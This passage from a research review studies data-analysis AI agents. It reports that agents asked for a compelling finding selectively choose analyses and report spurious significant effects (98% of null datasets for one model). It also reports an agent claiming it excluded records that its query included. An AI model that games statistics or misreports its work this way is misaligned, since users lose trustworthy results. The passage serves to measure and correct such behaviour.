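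In one application, the researchers gave GPT-6-Luna data from a 1994 study of New Jersey's minimum wage and asked for the most statistically compelling finding. The model reported that the minimum wage increase had added about three full-time-equivalent employees per restaurant (p = 0.025). On the smaller samples, it chose the same analysis 12.6% of the time when the result looked good and 7.2% of the time otherwise. The corrected p-value is 0.043, but it could be as high as 0.052 after allowing for the limited number of replays, so the finding is no longer clearly significant.

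The method also worked where the right answer was known. The researchers simulated an employment program with 2,000 participants and no effect on any of 18 outcomes, then asked agents for one compelling, defensible finding. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant effect in 54% of these datasets and GPT-6-Luna in 98%. The replay correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's rate to 5.1%, about what a valid test should give. The researchers also used data from three published studies, either shuffling only the treatment or inventing one, and there the rate fell from 97% to 5.9%. This negative control changes less of the data than shuffling every column, so the rest of the table stays realistic.

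The correction also misses some real effects. When the simulated program raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test chosen in advance would have detected it 79% of the time, and the replay test detected an effect 50% of the time. For an effect of 9.6 points, the rates were 99% and 88%. A user who can write down the analysis beforehand is better off doing that.

The formula also assumes that the agent's p-value would have been valid if someone had fixed the analysis in advance. It corrects for choosing among sound analyses, so it does not correct the p-value of an agent that always makes the same unsound choice.

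### RADAR's checks on individual operations

Rerunning an analysis can show that an answer is unstable without showing which step went wrong. *Fail Loudly* introduces RADAR, a system that checks individual steps. An agent using RADAR can act only through eight types of operation, such as loading a table, inspecting a column, running a database query or submitting an answer. Each operation specifies its inputs, and RADAR records the output, including the columns and the number of rows. RADAR compares a query with these records before running it.

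| Situation | What RADAR does |
|---|---|
| A filter looks for a text value that isn't in the column | Rejects the query and lists the values that are there |
| The query names a column that none of its tables has | Rejects the query |
| The query combines two tables without a rule for matching their rows | Asks for a rule, or for confirmation that the agent wants every combination |
| A filter or join returns no rows | Accepts the result but shows the agent the values involved |
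| The final answer has the wrong type or lacks a required file | Rejects the answer |

A filter for "United States" will find nothing in a column that contains only "USA" and "Canada". RADAR rejects such a filter, but it runs this check only if the agent has already listed every value in the column, because a value missing from a preview may appear further down. RADAR only warns about an empty result, since sometimes there really are no matching records.

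The check on combining tables caught an error in a task that asked for two top-five rankings side by side. An ordinary agent combined them without a matching rule, which pairs every row of one table with every row of the other and gives 25 rows instead of 5. The code ran without an error and the table looked fine. RADAR rejected the same step, and the agent then matched the entries by rank. Such a mistake could also raise a fit metric by filling the table with duplicate records.

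### RADAR's results

The researchers compared RADAR with DS-STAR, the agent that checks its own work in rounds, on three benchmarks. DS-STAR made 405 silent errors in the 580 runs in which it scored zero. RADAR made 289 silent errors and delivered nothing in 24 runs, compared with 84 for DS-STAR, so it did not reduce silent errors by giving up more often. The audit left out runs with partial credit, which may contain more silent errors.

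All the systems used the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table shows their average scores in percent, including those of two versions of RADAR that each lacked one part.

| Benchmark | Tasks | DS-STAR | RADAR | RADAR without runtime checks | RADAR without initial exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KramaBench (many files of different kinds) | 104 | 48.4 | 72.3 | 64.6 | 61.6 |
| DA-Code (data cleaning, exploration and machine learning) | 500 | 46.4 | 52.9 | 50.6 | 48.9 |
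| DABStep (financial data) | 450 | 32.9 | 52.4 | 42.2 | 44.2 |

The initial exploration finds the relevant files and shows the agent what they contain before it starts the analysis. Removing this step raised the number of silent errors from 289 to 409, about the same as for DS-STAR. Removing the runtime checks on operations raised it to 377. The exploration therefore prevented more silent errors than the checks did, although the checks mattered more for the scores on DABStep.

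RADAR was much better at preventing wrong transformations, such as bad joins, than wrong scope, such as using the wrong files or records. Among delivered results, the share with a wrong transformation fell from 12.4% to 3.7%, while the share with the wrong scope fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A bad join often conflicts with something in the records, such as a row count, but a scope error usually doesn't. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that says it excluded trial accounts when its query included them. The query is valid and every account in it exists, so only comparing it with the request or the explanation would reveal the mistake.

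RADAR would probably accept the lender's collection letters for the same reason. The column exists, its values are real and the rows match. The checks on filters, columns and joins also work only on database queries in a supported form, so an agent that does the same work in Python gets less scrutiny.

### Errors that pass every rule

Wrong answers can pass rule-based checks. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) describes an analytics agent whose checks use a company's definitions of its metrics, such as which filters a revenue figure requires. The checks rejected none of 140 correct queries, but 14 of 86 answers that passed them in development were wrong, and so were 8 of 24 in a later test. The checks run in two stages that use the same definitions, so both can miss an error in a definition.

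Specific rules can work very well on the errors they were written for. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) tested agents that build computer models of factories. Checking that a model builds and runs caught only 4 of 45 defects that the researchers had planted. Eight checks on the factory's behavior flagged 16 of the 30 silent errors in the agents' own models. One of the eight, which checks that no worker or machine is busy while its station is stopped, caught all 15 errors of one kind without a false alarm. The eight checks together caught only one of the other 15 silent errors.

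### Wrong assumptions about raw data

An agent can also make a mistake before it runs any query, by wrongly assuming how a file works. In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman describe a file of S&P 500 members that lists the company codes for each date in one long string. An agent that reads only the first code in each string would produce a tidy table of one company's returns and present it as the whole index.

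The benchmark DiscRun-Bench has ten groups of tasks with problems in the raw files. It scores separately whether the agent got the right values and whether it warned the user about the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both now outdated, did well on some problems and badly on others. Together they missed a problem with units in 1 of 38 cases, but a mismatch between a file and its documentation in 36 of 37.

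Chen and Arifuzzaman then had Haiku start by writing a short plan of its goals, likely input files and expected outputs. After Haiku finished, a separate step checked the answer and could send it back. The share of problems that Haiku mentioned rose from 0.74 to 0.90, and its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.90. The plan accounted for 57% of the gain in score, and the review and retry for only 6%. Much of the rest came from accepting answers in slightly the wrong format, which doesn't reflect better analysis.

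This fits RADAR's results, where exploring the data first prevented more silent errors than checking later. It also fits CausalDS's results, where most reasoning failures were already present when the agent named its method. The evidence from DiscRun-Bench is weaker, because a program looked for keywords to decide whether the agent had given a warning, and the same procedure did not help two less capable models.

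### Runs and effort

The methods differ enormously in how much computing they need.

| Method | Amount of work in the tests |
|---|---|
| Shuffled-data checks | 200 complete runs per question |
| Replay test | 240 to 640 extra runs per result in simulations, and 1,000 and 3,000 in two applications |
| RADAR | One run per task, averaging 89 seconds on KramaBench and costing $1.16 for all 104 tasks |
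| Planning and review in DiscRun-Bench | About 1.36 times as much text processed as in an ordinary run |

RADAR was faster and cheaper than DS-STAR, which averaged 307 seconds per task on KramaBench and cost $3.47 in total. RADAR takes effort to set up because the agent has to work through its operations from the start, so a user can't apply it to a finished spreadsheet or script.

The shuffled-data checks require no access to the agent's inner workings, only a clear yes-or-no question and a program that makes the altered tables. If each run took ten minutes, 200 runs would take about 33 hours in sequence, but they can run in parallel. Most users could also do far fewer runs, since for 8 of the 11 datasets, five to ten runs on each kind of data gave the same verdict as the full 100 more than 95% of the time. The footballer dataset needed about 15 runs on each kind, and the school and mortgage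 datasets needed 50 or more.

Two or three runs are too few, because if all of them happen to score above 50, every average drawn from them is also above 50, and the first check gives a tiny p-value however weak the evidence is. A reasonable plan is to start with ten runs on the real table and ten on shuffled copies, and to continue only if the average is near 50 or the two sets of scores overlap noticeably.
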